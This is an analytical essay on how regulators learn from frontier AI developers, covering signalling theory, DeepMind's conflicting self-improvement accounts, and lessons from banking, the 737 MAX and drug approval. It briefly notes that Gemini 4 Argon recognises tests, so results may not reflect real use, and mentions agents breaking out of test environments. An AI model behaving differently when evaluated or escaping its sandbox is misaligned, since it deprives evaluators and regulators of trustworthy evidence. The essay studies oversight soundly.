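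The regulator's expected loss falls from 0.083 without any consultation to 0.016 with it. Taking square roots, its typical error falls from about 29 days to about 13. The gain shrinks quickly as the company's interest moves away from the regulator's:

| How much weaker the company wants the rule (*b*) | Distinct messages | Regulator's expected loss after consulting | Expected loss if the company wrote the rule |
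|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

A company that wants 10 days less can say only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. One that wants 25 days less can say nothing useful, so the regulator sets 50 days whatever it hears. These are the best cases, and there is always another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores the company and the company, knowing this, says whatever it likes.

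A "high" rating is more useful to officials than a "low" one, because it narrows the right wait to a span of 13 days, while "low" leaves a span of 53. A company that wants a short wait has no reason to exaggerate the risk, so officials can take a warning almost at face value. Reassurance is less informative because it comes from companies with middling models as well as those with very safe ones. For example, in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, its October 2026 model, Google DeepMind acknowledged that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the company's thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks and biological threats (quoted in thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The company also rated the risk from AI speeding up AI research as low so far in the same report. An official with no other evidence should put more weight on the admission than on the reassurance,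 although "cannot rule out" is a loose phrase.

The last column of the table weakens the case for consultation. If the company wrote the rule, every wait would be five days too short, but the regulator's expected loss would be 0.0025, less than a sixth of what it is after consulting. In this model, letting the company write the rule is better than consulting it, and better than deciding with no information until *b* reaches about 0.29. This is an argument for self-regulation where a company's interests are close to the public's, but it assumes that officials know *b* and that *b* stays the same once nobody else is involved in the decision. A regulator that lets the company write the rule because it guesses *b* is 0.05, when it is really 0.4, would do better to ignore the company.

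The company also loses from cheap talk. Its expected loss is about 0.018 with three messages, but would fall to 0.0025 if officials could trust an exact figure from it. So before a company knows how risky its next model will be, it has a selfish reason to want a way to prove what it says.

### What silence means when officials can check

In the other main branch of the theory, a company can prove what it says, and it may withhold information but cannot lie. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and by Paul Milgrom, whose paper was *Good News and Bad News*. The argument is that officials can infer a bad result from a company's silence. Suppose companies have all run the same risk test, want the weakest rule they can get, and can either publish the result or withhold it. If officials assumed that a silent company had an average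 risk of 0.5, every company with a lower result would publish it. The silent ones would then average 0.75, so companies with results between 0.5 and 0.75 would publish too. This continues until only the company with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing, so officials assume the worst of any company that stays silent.

This works only if officials know that the company has a result. Suppose there is one chance in four that a company never ran the test, and it has no way to prove that it didn't. Officials can then no longer assume that a silent company is hiding a bad result. In equilibrium, companies that ran the test publish risks below two-thirds and hide risks above it. Half of the silent companies never ran the test and have an average risk of 0.5, while the other half are hiding results that average 0.83, so officials estimate a risk of 0.67 for every silent company. In general,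 if *q* is the chance that no test took place, companies hide any risk above 1/(1 + √*q*). Even when *q* is only one in a hundred, the worst 9% of results stay hidden.

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without the safety report that normally comes with such a release. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Under the unravelling argument, officials should have assumed that the results were bad, but the results might also have been unfinished, or the company might have been in a hurry, and outsiders could not tell which. Companies can also have respectable reasons for silence. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a university index that scores developers on openness, Google declines to name the main sources of its new human-written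 training data "for safety and security reasons". The index gives credit to a developer that explains that its contracts forbid it to disclose what it paid for data. When silence has several innocent explanations, companies with something to hide can use them as excuses.

A safety report on a frontier model contains some claims that outsiders can check and others that they cannot. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat a public benchmark on it, so a false score is likely to be discovered. Outsiders cannot repeat tests on a version without safeguards, on an unreleased model or on the company's internal systems, so claims about those tests are cheap talk or close to it. Most of the claims that matter most for catastrophic risk are of this kind. Whether a claim can be checked also depends on who is reading it. The UK's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview and could verify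 Anthropic's claims about it, but for regulators in Brussels those claims were cheap talk until the institute published its results.

Argon's report is 217 pages long, but thezvi complains that it gives many scores without any way to tell what they mean, that trade secrecy keeps its description of safeguards vague, and that it compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead. Each comparison may be accurate, but a regulator also has to notice which comparison is missing and ask why, and a ministry with two people on AI policy may not have anyone who can do that.

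Kartik's own model falls between the two theories. Speakers can lie, but they risk a penalty such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. They therefore exaggerate in their own favour, and those with the strongest incentive to look good cluster at the favourable end of the scale. For safety reports, this suggests that officials should discount favourable claims somewhat and shouldn't try to rank the companies that all report very low risk. Heavier penalties for false statements reduce the exaggeration but don't address facts that a company leaves out.

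### Asking more than one company

Asking several companies and comparing their answers does not always give a regulator all the relevant facts. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts when those facts are verifiable, as is commonly believed. A decision-maker who understands the subject and knows what each party wants may not need competition, because scepticism towards one party's silence can be enough. A decision-maker who lacks that knowledge generally cannot rely on competition to make up for it, though competition does help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

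The result is less favorable for cheap talk, where experts cannot prove what they say. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan let a decision-maker hear two such experts in turn. If both lean the same way, consulting both never helps. If the regulator that set the waiting period faced one company with *b* = 0.05 and another with *b* = 0.1, it would do best to listen to the first and ignore the second. If the experts lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can lead them to reveal everything they know.

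Krishna and Morgan's experts speak in turn, and that matters. Suppose officials instead question two companies separately, both companies know the same risk exactly, and officials adopt the stricter answer. If one company tells the truth, the other gains nothing by understating the risk, since the stricter answer counts anyway, and loses by overstating it. Honest answers are therefore an equilibrium. But answers that understate the risk by the same amount are also an equilibrium, and both companies would prefer it. They could coordinate on it in a short conversation beforehand or through a joint submission from an industry body. In practice, the companies also do not know the same risk. Each knows its own models, so officials cannot check one company's claim about an unreleased model against another company's answer.

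Gentzkow and Kamenica restate a result from Milgrom and Roberts that all verifiable facts come out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. If frontier models in general need a long delay before release, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no commercial reason to prove it, because all three would lose time under such a rule. But if one way of measuring models is misleading, a company it treats harshly will want officials to know and will have the evidence, as in the dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI over pretraining loss. Officials can therefore expect rivals to correct each other about which companies a rule covers and how models are measured, but not about how strict the rule should be.

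Consultation with developers therefore lacks a party that wants a stricter rule and can prove its case. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why two partisans can be better than one neutral investigator. Looking for evidence takes effort, and a single investigator rewarded according to the resulting decision has little reason to look for evidence on both sides. Evidence for one side moves the decision, but evidence for both cancels out. Such an investigator tends to stop after finding the first piece, or to bury the second. Two advocates who are each rewarded only if their own side wins will both keep looking. The drawback is that each also hides whatever hurts its case, so the decision-maker depends on the opponent to find it.

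Frontier AI has only half of this arrangement. Developers have strong reasons to look for evidence against strict rules, even without extra reward. Safety charities, unions and academic critics have the opposite motive, but they can't test unreleased models or read incident logs, so they often argue from published work about older systems. An advocate without evidence adds little in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory. Adding more critics to a consultation makes the list of participants look balanced, but it doesn't much change what officials learn unless some of those critics can see the same material as the companies.

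### Three assumptions that fit AI badly

In Crawford and Sobel's model the regulator knows how far and in which direction the company's wishes differ from its own, but real officials have to guess. A company might favour a stricter rule because it would hurt a rival more. Its warnings about risk then lose the special credibility of statements made against the speaker's interest. The same is true of warnings from a company that attracts customers or investors by describing its product as dangerously powerful.

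Officials can learn about a company's bias over time. *A Theory of Advocates* describes a planner who takes advice from the same biased source over a series of decisions and learns how accurate it was, which restrains the source. Frontier developers also meet the same officials repeatedly. But this restrains them only if officials soon find out whether the advice was right, and for many claims about frontier models that takes longer than the model stays in use. A company could also use accurate advice on small matters to gain officials' trust, then mislead them on a large one.

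The basic model also has a single issue, while a real consultation covers dozens, which can help the regulator. A company that wants less testing overall may not mind how officials divide a fixed testing budget between cyberattacks and biology. Its advice on that question can be honest, even if its advice on the size of the budget is worthless. Officials therefore do better to ask a company which of two risks is more serious than to ask how serious either one is. They still have to watch for questions where the ranking has commercial consequences, such as which of two tests a rival is more likely to fail. Deimen and Szalay study communication on several issues at once when the speaker also chooses what to learn. Their model implies that a company whose interests are further from the regulator's will end up both less informed and less accurate.

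The assumption that fits worst may be that the company knows its own model, because it rarely does in full. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, an earlier safety report under the company's own risk framework, describes its estimates of the harm someone could do with the model's help as highly uncertain, for lack of historical data. Argon also recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, which thezvi considers one of the main findings of the report on Argon, and the evidence is mixed on how much this changes the results. A company can therefore report its scores honestly and still be wrong about how the model behaves in use.

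Some of a developer's ignorance may be deliberate. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) models a speaker who must make an effort to find things out and a listener who cannot see how much effort the speaker made. Under its assumptions, the speaker reveals everything they know in every equilibrium, because someone who planned to hide a detail would not bother to discover it. A developer that behaved this way would hand over every relevant document a regulator demanded, but the documents would not answer the hardest questions because nobody at the company had looked into them. A developer that designs its own tests can also choose ones that find little, much as banks' own risk models tended to produce low estimates when regulators used them to set capital requirements. In that situation, officials learn more by specifying which tests a company must run than by demanding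 its existing files.

### Google's two accounts of self-improvement

A company can send conflicting signals even when no official has asked it a question. In October 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addressed recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors. The Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises its findings. The company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and judged the risk low for now, partly on the basis of a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share of changes that staff delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Argon scored above the trend on the company's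 internal capability index, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind since August, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The leap included Argon, whose score DeepMind had attributed to money and chips six weeks earlier. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the size of the effect (unwire.hk, 2026, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*).

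Kavukcuoglu's own explanation makes it unlikely that the two accounts differ because things changed between October and November. In Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, a Spanish report on the interview, he also credits decisions that DeepMind made six or seven months earlier and insists that there was no sudden change. That puts the decisions in April or May, well within the period that the October report covers.

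The figures suggest a better explanation. DeepMind's internal index, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. A team writing a safety report can correctly say that it found no significant speed-up, and an executive who believes the 30% is real can sincerely call self-improvement a major factor. But a non-significant difference in a short, noisy series is weak evidence that there was no speed-up, so the safety report's wording is more reassuring than its numbers.

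Each account also suited its audience. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for extra safeguards at certain levels of ability in AI research, so a safety report that finds acceleration brings costs. Investors, however, want to hear that there is acceleration. The Next Web reported that in August DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said self-improvement was becoming a key part of the case for investing in AI and admitted that current revenue could not justify the spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars in market value on a single day in the autumn because its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026 worried investors. A company in this position has no single bias *b*, because it wants officials to believe that the effect is small and shareholders to believe that it is large.

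Google's other leaders disagreed in public too. In October the co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement. Later that month the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a podcast that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI", as Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports first-hand. His remark disappoints investors who hope for a self-improving machine, so on Crawford and Sobel's logic it deserves some weight. But it is about the end state, in which AI develops AI without people, and does not show how much faster the work now goes. Pichai said in the same interview that self-improvement loops already ran alongside researchers in various parts of model development. People with less at stake in Google's message were more worried. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*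 reports that most researchers interviewed by the firm Gladstone AI, including DeepMind staff, expected self-improvement to emerge within three to 12 months.

An official who had only the report's summary and the interview would have two confident but conflicting statements. The underlying numbers are more useful, even though DeepMind calculates them itself and nobody outside the company can repeat the 92 tests. Officials could ask for the index's monthly values since September, to see whether the steeper slope has held, and for the share of code changes that staff now hand over entirely to agents.

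## What happened in banking, aviation and medicines when regulators relied on firms' knowledge?

Only Google can check whether its accounts of self-improvement are true. In banking, aviation and medicines, where regulators have relied on firms' knowledge for decades, outsiders can check firms' accounts against official records of loan defaults, aircraft crashes and patients' illnesses.

### Banks that rated their own borrowers

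A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Capital costs more than deposits, so most banks would rather hold less of it. Under the first international capital standard, Basel I of 1988, an unsecured loan to any company required the same amount of capital, so a bank could lend to riskier companies at higher interest without holding more. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year and required less capital when that estimate was lower.

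Banks knew things that supervisors didn't. Their models drew on borrowers' accounts and on judgements such as how good a company's managers were. Supervisors required a bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and to check it against actual defaults every year. They approved models one loan portfolio at a time, and the whole process could take five years.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used that delay to test the banks' estimates. They used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million for 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had adopted the model-based approach. While approval was under way, these banks estimated default risk for all their corporate loans, but the estimates affected capital requirements only in portfolios that supervisors had already approved. Some companies borrowed from two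 of these banks at once, with one loan in an approved portfolio and the other in a portfolio not yet approved. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been about the same.

Banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when those estimates set the banks' capital requirements. Over the whole sample, banks reported an average risk of 1.8% on loans where the estimate set capital, but 2.6% of those loans defaulted. On the other loans, they reported an average risk of 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The difference persisted every year to 2012, including during the recovery, so the recession at the start of the period can't explain it.

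Banks understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, required capital rises steeply with risk among the safest borrowers and more slowly after that. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups by reported risk. In the lowest group, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. A €100 unsecured loan in that group therefore required €1.90 of capital when it should have required €6.10. In the highest group, the default rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Sorting by reported risk explains part of this pattern, because loans whose risk was underestimated by honest mistake tend to land in the lowest group. But honest mistakes would also make the estimates in the highest group too high, and banks underestimated the risk there as well.

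If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans. This figure is rough, and €24.4 billion of it comes from the lowest group, where the sorting exaggerates the gap.

The banks seem to have known about the risk. They charged 8.8% interest on average on the loans they reported as safer, and 7.9% on the others. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risk than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year. None of this required falsifying figures, and Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. The bias came in with new loans. Estimates for loans granted in the year after the reform understated risk by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more than estimates for loans granted in the year before. Estimates for existing loans did not fall when a portfolio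 moved to the new rules, and supervisors would have noticed if they had.

The higher interest rates are evidence against a more innocent explanation, that the bank whose model is too optimistic about a company offers the best terms and wins the business. That may still have happened in some cases.

The models were still informative. Those already used to set capital requirements were better at separating borrowers who would default from those who would not. Banks ranked their borrowers roughly correctly by risk but understated the overall level of risk. Cheap talk can similarly convey a ranking of risks but not their size.

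Supervisors missed the bias partly because they checked hundreds of models one at a time, each with data on few defaults, and never saw the interest rates. Behn and colleagues think their evidence is consistent with supervisors being either naive or captured, and they do not claim to have proved capture. The banks that adopted the models gained from them, increasing their lending by about 9% relative to other banks.

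Regulators responded by limiting the banks' discretion. The final Basel III package of 2017 set minimum risk estimates and limited how far a bank's models could reduce its capital requirement below the standard one. The European Central Bank (ECB) launched more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' models. The European Banking Authority now compares the models across banks every year, and EBA (2026) reports continued progress in making them consistent.

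For at least one kind of loan, the average bias has since reversed. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) examined EU banks' loans to small and medium-sized companies from 2017 onwards. The default rates that banks estimated were on average 1.5 times the actual rates. Some banks' estimates were still too low, and these covered between 3.0% and 16.7% of the lending, depending on the statistical test. The estimates are supposed to be long-run averages, so they should exceed actual defaults in good years anyway.

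In March 2026 three American agencies proposed going further by removing banks' own models from the rules on credit and operational risk, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). Banks could still use their own models for trading risk if supervisors approved them desk by desk, as Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains.

However, keeping firms at a distance can reduce the information regulators get from them. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) examines the ECB's takeover of large-bank supervision from national authorities. The ECB required more capital than national supervisors had for lending to the same company, and it ended the favourable treatment that local supervisors had given to larger banks. But the banks' models also became less informative. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) nevertheless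 favours simpler rules such as the leverage ratio, which measures capital against total assets regardless of their risk.

### The flight-control software of the 737 MAX

Bank supervisors at least received a number for every loan, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) never received some of the facts it most needed about Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA cannot examine every part of an airliner itself, so the law lets it delegate certification work to the manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

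The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS used data from a single sensor, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor on each plane gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

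The fullest official account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that covered about 600,000 pages of records, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The facts Boeing had kept to itself included a simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.

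Business Jet Traveler reports that no rule required Boeing to share this result with the FAA or customers, although the committee called the omission inexcusable. One pilot's slow response is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it would have given the FAA a reason to order more tests. Boeing also failed to disclose that an alert for disagreement between the sensors, which was supposed to be standard, did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

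An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had already examined the certification in 2019. It found that FAA staff knew about MCAS, but information had reached separate groups in fragments, so few could see what the whole system did. During development, Boeing had also increased how far each MCAS activation could move the tail surface that controls pitch, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The FAA could have checked both the system's overall function and this change if it had known to ask about them.

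The FAA had its own engineers and could refuse certification. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the House committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their technical experts at Boeing's urging. After the MAX's second crash, the FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, two days after China and one day after the EU.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including the workings and failure modes of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must validate the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA also individually approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties.

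The law kept delegation but tried to make it safer. It created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of this work had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against those employees. The panel found that some opportunities remained because Boeing still influenced the employees' pay and job security. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX jets in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks.

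### Drug trials, fees and deadlines

A pharmaceutical company knows far more about its new drug than anyone else, and it cannot sell the drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. To get approval, it must submit its trial results, generally including the records of individual patients. The agency's statisticians rerun the analysis, and its inspectors visit trial sites. This is much closer to verifiable disclosure than anything in banking or aviation. The main dispute about capture has been over money and time.

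Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review work, and in return the agency commits to review deadlines. It aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and on priority ones within six. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, so patients got new medicines more than a year sooner and companies gained a year of sales. Critics quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) objected that the fees made the FDA dependent on the industry it regulates. The agency and the industry renegotiate the targets every five years.

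Daniel Carpenter, who with David Moss proposed the strict definition of capture, tested the effect of the deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Their 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* used approval times for new drugs from 1950 to 2004. After the law took effect, approvals clustered in the weeks just before the deadline. Drugs approved in the two months before it had about five times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons and about four times the odds of a later warning of the most serious kind.

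Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates are very imprecise, with confidence intervals from just above one to more than 20. FDA staff also disputed parts of the data in a letter to the journal. Difficult applications take longer, so the drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. If that were the only reason for their problems, drugs that took even longer should have had more problems, but they had fewer.

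This evidence concerns deadlines, and it does not show that the fees made reviewers favour the companies. Cohen, Gurun and Li, in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators also hurry when no industry agreement sets the date. Around the world, approvals surge at the end of the month and the end of the year, and drugs approved in those surges have more safety problems later. The American fees may still matter indirectly, because the companies that pay them also negotiate how long a review should take.

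Companies also meet the FDA to discuss trial design long before they apply for approval. The case for these meetings rests largely on what goes wrong without good planning. In a 2014 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA reviewed 302 first applications for new drugs from 2000 to 2012. Half failed on the first attempt, and nearly half of those won approval later, after a median delay of 435 days. Common defects included uncertainty about the right dose and outcome measures that did not reflect a real benefit to patients. Officials can point out such mistakes before a company has spent years on a trial, but the review does not show how often meetings prevent them. Comparing companies that asked for meetings with those that didn't would not show this reliably either, because better-organised companies may be more likely to ask.

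The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how early contact can go wrong. Two House committees reported in 2022 that the FDA and the drug's maker, Biogen, had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges within a year. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. The FDA's own statistical reviewer objected to the evidence, and almost all the advisers voted that it was insufficient. The agency approved the drug in 2021 anyway, because it reduced plaque in the brain, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. Nobody had hidden the data, and the FDA had the expertise to interpret it, but its managers had spent a year working out the best case for the drug with Biogen.

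### How frontier AI compares

| | Banking | Aviation | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the regulator check the data? | Yes, but only as borrowers defaulted | Yes, but it did not know what to ask for | Yes, before approval, from patient records | Only where the company gives access |
| Did it have its own experts? | Yes, but too few for the number of models | Yes, but managers overruled some of them | Yes, and managers overruled them on aducanumab | Strong in Britain's AI Security Institute, thinner elsewhere |
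| Could it refuse approval? | Yes, for each model | Yes, for the aircraft | Yes, for the drug | No approval needed before release |

The banking, aviation and medicines regulators could all refuse approval, so that power alone does not explain why some did better than others. Being able to refuse is useful only if officials know what they are approving. Having experts was not enough either, because managers at both the FAA and the FDA set aside their own staff's advice.

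Frontier AI is most like banking in that companies' own measurements determine their costs. A bank's risk estimate determined how much capital it had to hold, and a developer's test results can determine which safeguards its own safety framework requires. The German evidence suggests that bias is most likely near the threshold where a result would raise a developer's costs, and more likely in results for new models than in revised results for old ones. It also suggests that this bias can arise without anyone making a false statement.

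Regulators can check banks' risk estimates against outcomes more easily than they can check AI developers' estimates. Behn and colleagues' German study covered 237,985 loans on which the banks' estimates set capital requirements. Thousands of those loans defaulted, so anyone with the credit register could see that the estimates were wrong. No one has a comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks. Smaller, more frequent events, such as agents breaking out of test environments, could eventually provide a similar check, but only if companies count them in the same way. The German study also relied on two banks rating the same borrower, whereas two developers rarely measure the same unreleased model.

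The aviation case most resembles frontier AI in the gaps in its reporting requirements. Boeing did not have to report its simulator result, and California did not consider OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face to be reportable under SB 53. In both cases, the people who wrote the rules did not anticipate what information they would need. The Boeing employees who did the FAA's work also resemble invited evaluators such as METR, because both depend on the company they assess.

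But the FAA delegated a job it already knew how to do. It had detailed standards for airworthiness, built up over decades of accident investigations, and could take the work back, as it did in 2019. Governments have no such standards for frontier models, and most have no certification work to take back. A certified aircraft also stays much the same until its manufacturer asks to change it, while developers revise their models and safeguards every few months.

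Many who want stricter rules on AI look to medicines. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that developers should need a regulator's approval, drawing on the FDA and on *An FDA for AI* by Carpenter and Ezell. The FDA has already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Drug approval is an attractive example because a company earns nothing from a drug until it has satisfied the agency, which gives it a strong reason to hand over its data. A frontier developer can sell a model without such approval, and can profit from an unreleased model by using it for its own research.

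A drug also works the same way whether or not it is in a trial, but models such as Gemini 4 Argon can recognise tests, so even complete, honestly reported results may not show how they behave in use. Trial patients roughly resemble the people who will take the drug, while a general-purpose model's users will find uses that no test anticipated.

Time would be an even greater difficulty. A ten-month review is fast for a medicine that doctors may prescribe for decades, but a frontier model can be out of date by then. A regulator that approved models would therefore face much shorter deadlines than the FDA does, and developers would press for even shorter ones. If the drug evidence carries over, models approved in the last days before a deadline would warrant the most concern.

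## Does consultation give a few developers disproportionate influence?

Consultation exists so that interested parties, such as a developer seeking a shorter review or a charity seeking a longer one, can try to influence the regulator. A developer has disproportionate influence if it gets more than its facts and arguments justify. This is hard to observe because officials rarely record why they changed their minds.

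### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for claiming that an industry has captured a regulator. The claimant should state what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could show the statement to be wrong. The claimant should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. There must also be evidence that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to cause an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss accept that this strict test will miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

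A rule that matches a company's request is not enough to show that the company influenced it. Suppose OpenAI asks for 72 hours to report a serious incident, and the final rule allows 72 hours. Officials may have taken the number from OpenAI or from the EU's data protection law, which gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's more general point that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

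Evidence of a motive does not prove capture either. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms that already met the US limits on cotton dust in workplaces no longer asked to change them. He presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might have survived because American institutions make any policy hard to change, or because the public supported them. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), a chapter in the same book, adds that the public's interest and the industry's sometimes coincide. The Civil Aeronautics Board's protection of existing airlines comes closest to passing the test, but even that case lacks firm evidence that the airlines' own actions caused the protection.

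The public interest is particularly hard to define for frontier AI. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statute as a benchmark, so that capture means an industry has pushed an agency away from what the legislature enacted. That works when an agency applies a settled law, but much of the consultation on frontier AI happens while governments are still writing the law. Experts also disagree about what the law is for. Wei and colleagues heard 14 different goals across 17 interviews. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. A rule that lets companies release models sooner may look like capture to someone who puts safety first and like good policy to someone who puts innovation first.

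California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations illustrates how demanding the test is. There is a plausible case that the rule is too weak, but almost none that Anthropic set out to weaken it. If the public interest lies in covering every frontier model, the threshold falls short, as Anthropic's late disclosure about its 2026 models showed. Anthropic had supported the law, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10²⁶, so California's legislators did not need Anthropic to suggest it. Anthropic has also since recommended a lower threshold.

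### What business gets from American rulemaking

The United States is a good place to study influence because most agencies post the comments they receive, so researchers can compare what each group asked for with the final rule. According to a literature review by Tran and colleagues, several early studies, including Marissa Golden's 1998 study of who takes part in rulemaking and whom agencies listen to, found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence.

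Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business comments influenced the final rules and other comments did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

That result alone cannot distinguish pressure from good advice, because companies may have sent more useful comments. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups. She found that the groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention, while the president's attention made no such difference. If comments worked only through the facts in them, attention from Congress should not matter. However, an agency under scrutiny may follow Congress's wishes, which leaves less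 room for anyone's comments, including well-founded ones. Either way, companies are likely to have the most influence on details that few others follow, such as how to count the computation used in reinforcement learning.

Agencies concede less than the volume of comments might suggest. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, but much less often when the commenter wanted a different policy. Comments on a rule's legal basis received the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy.

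Alexander Love's 2026 study, which Tran and colleagues summarise, covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. According to Love, agencies do this because they want a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Counting every citation of a company's comment as a success would therefore overstate the company's influence about threefold.

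Love's figure may also understate influence, because a company that likes the draft will ask the agency not to change it. If the company helped shape that draft, its influence will not appear as a change. Early contact can put a problem on an agency's agenda, or keep it off, before there is a draft to comment on.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) rules on toxic air pollutants. Before the EPA proposed a rule, it had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups, a ratio of 120 to 1. During the public comment period, industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%, or about 20 to 1. Once a rule was final, industry filed only about twice as many petitions and lawsuits as public interest groups did. The imbalance was greatest before the proposal, the stage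 least visible to outsiders. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports that 83% of the changes between the proposed and final rules weakened the rules.

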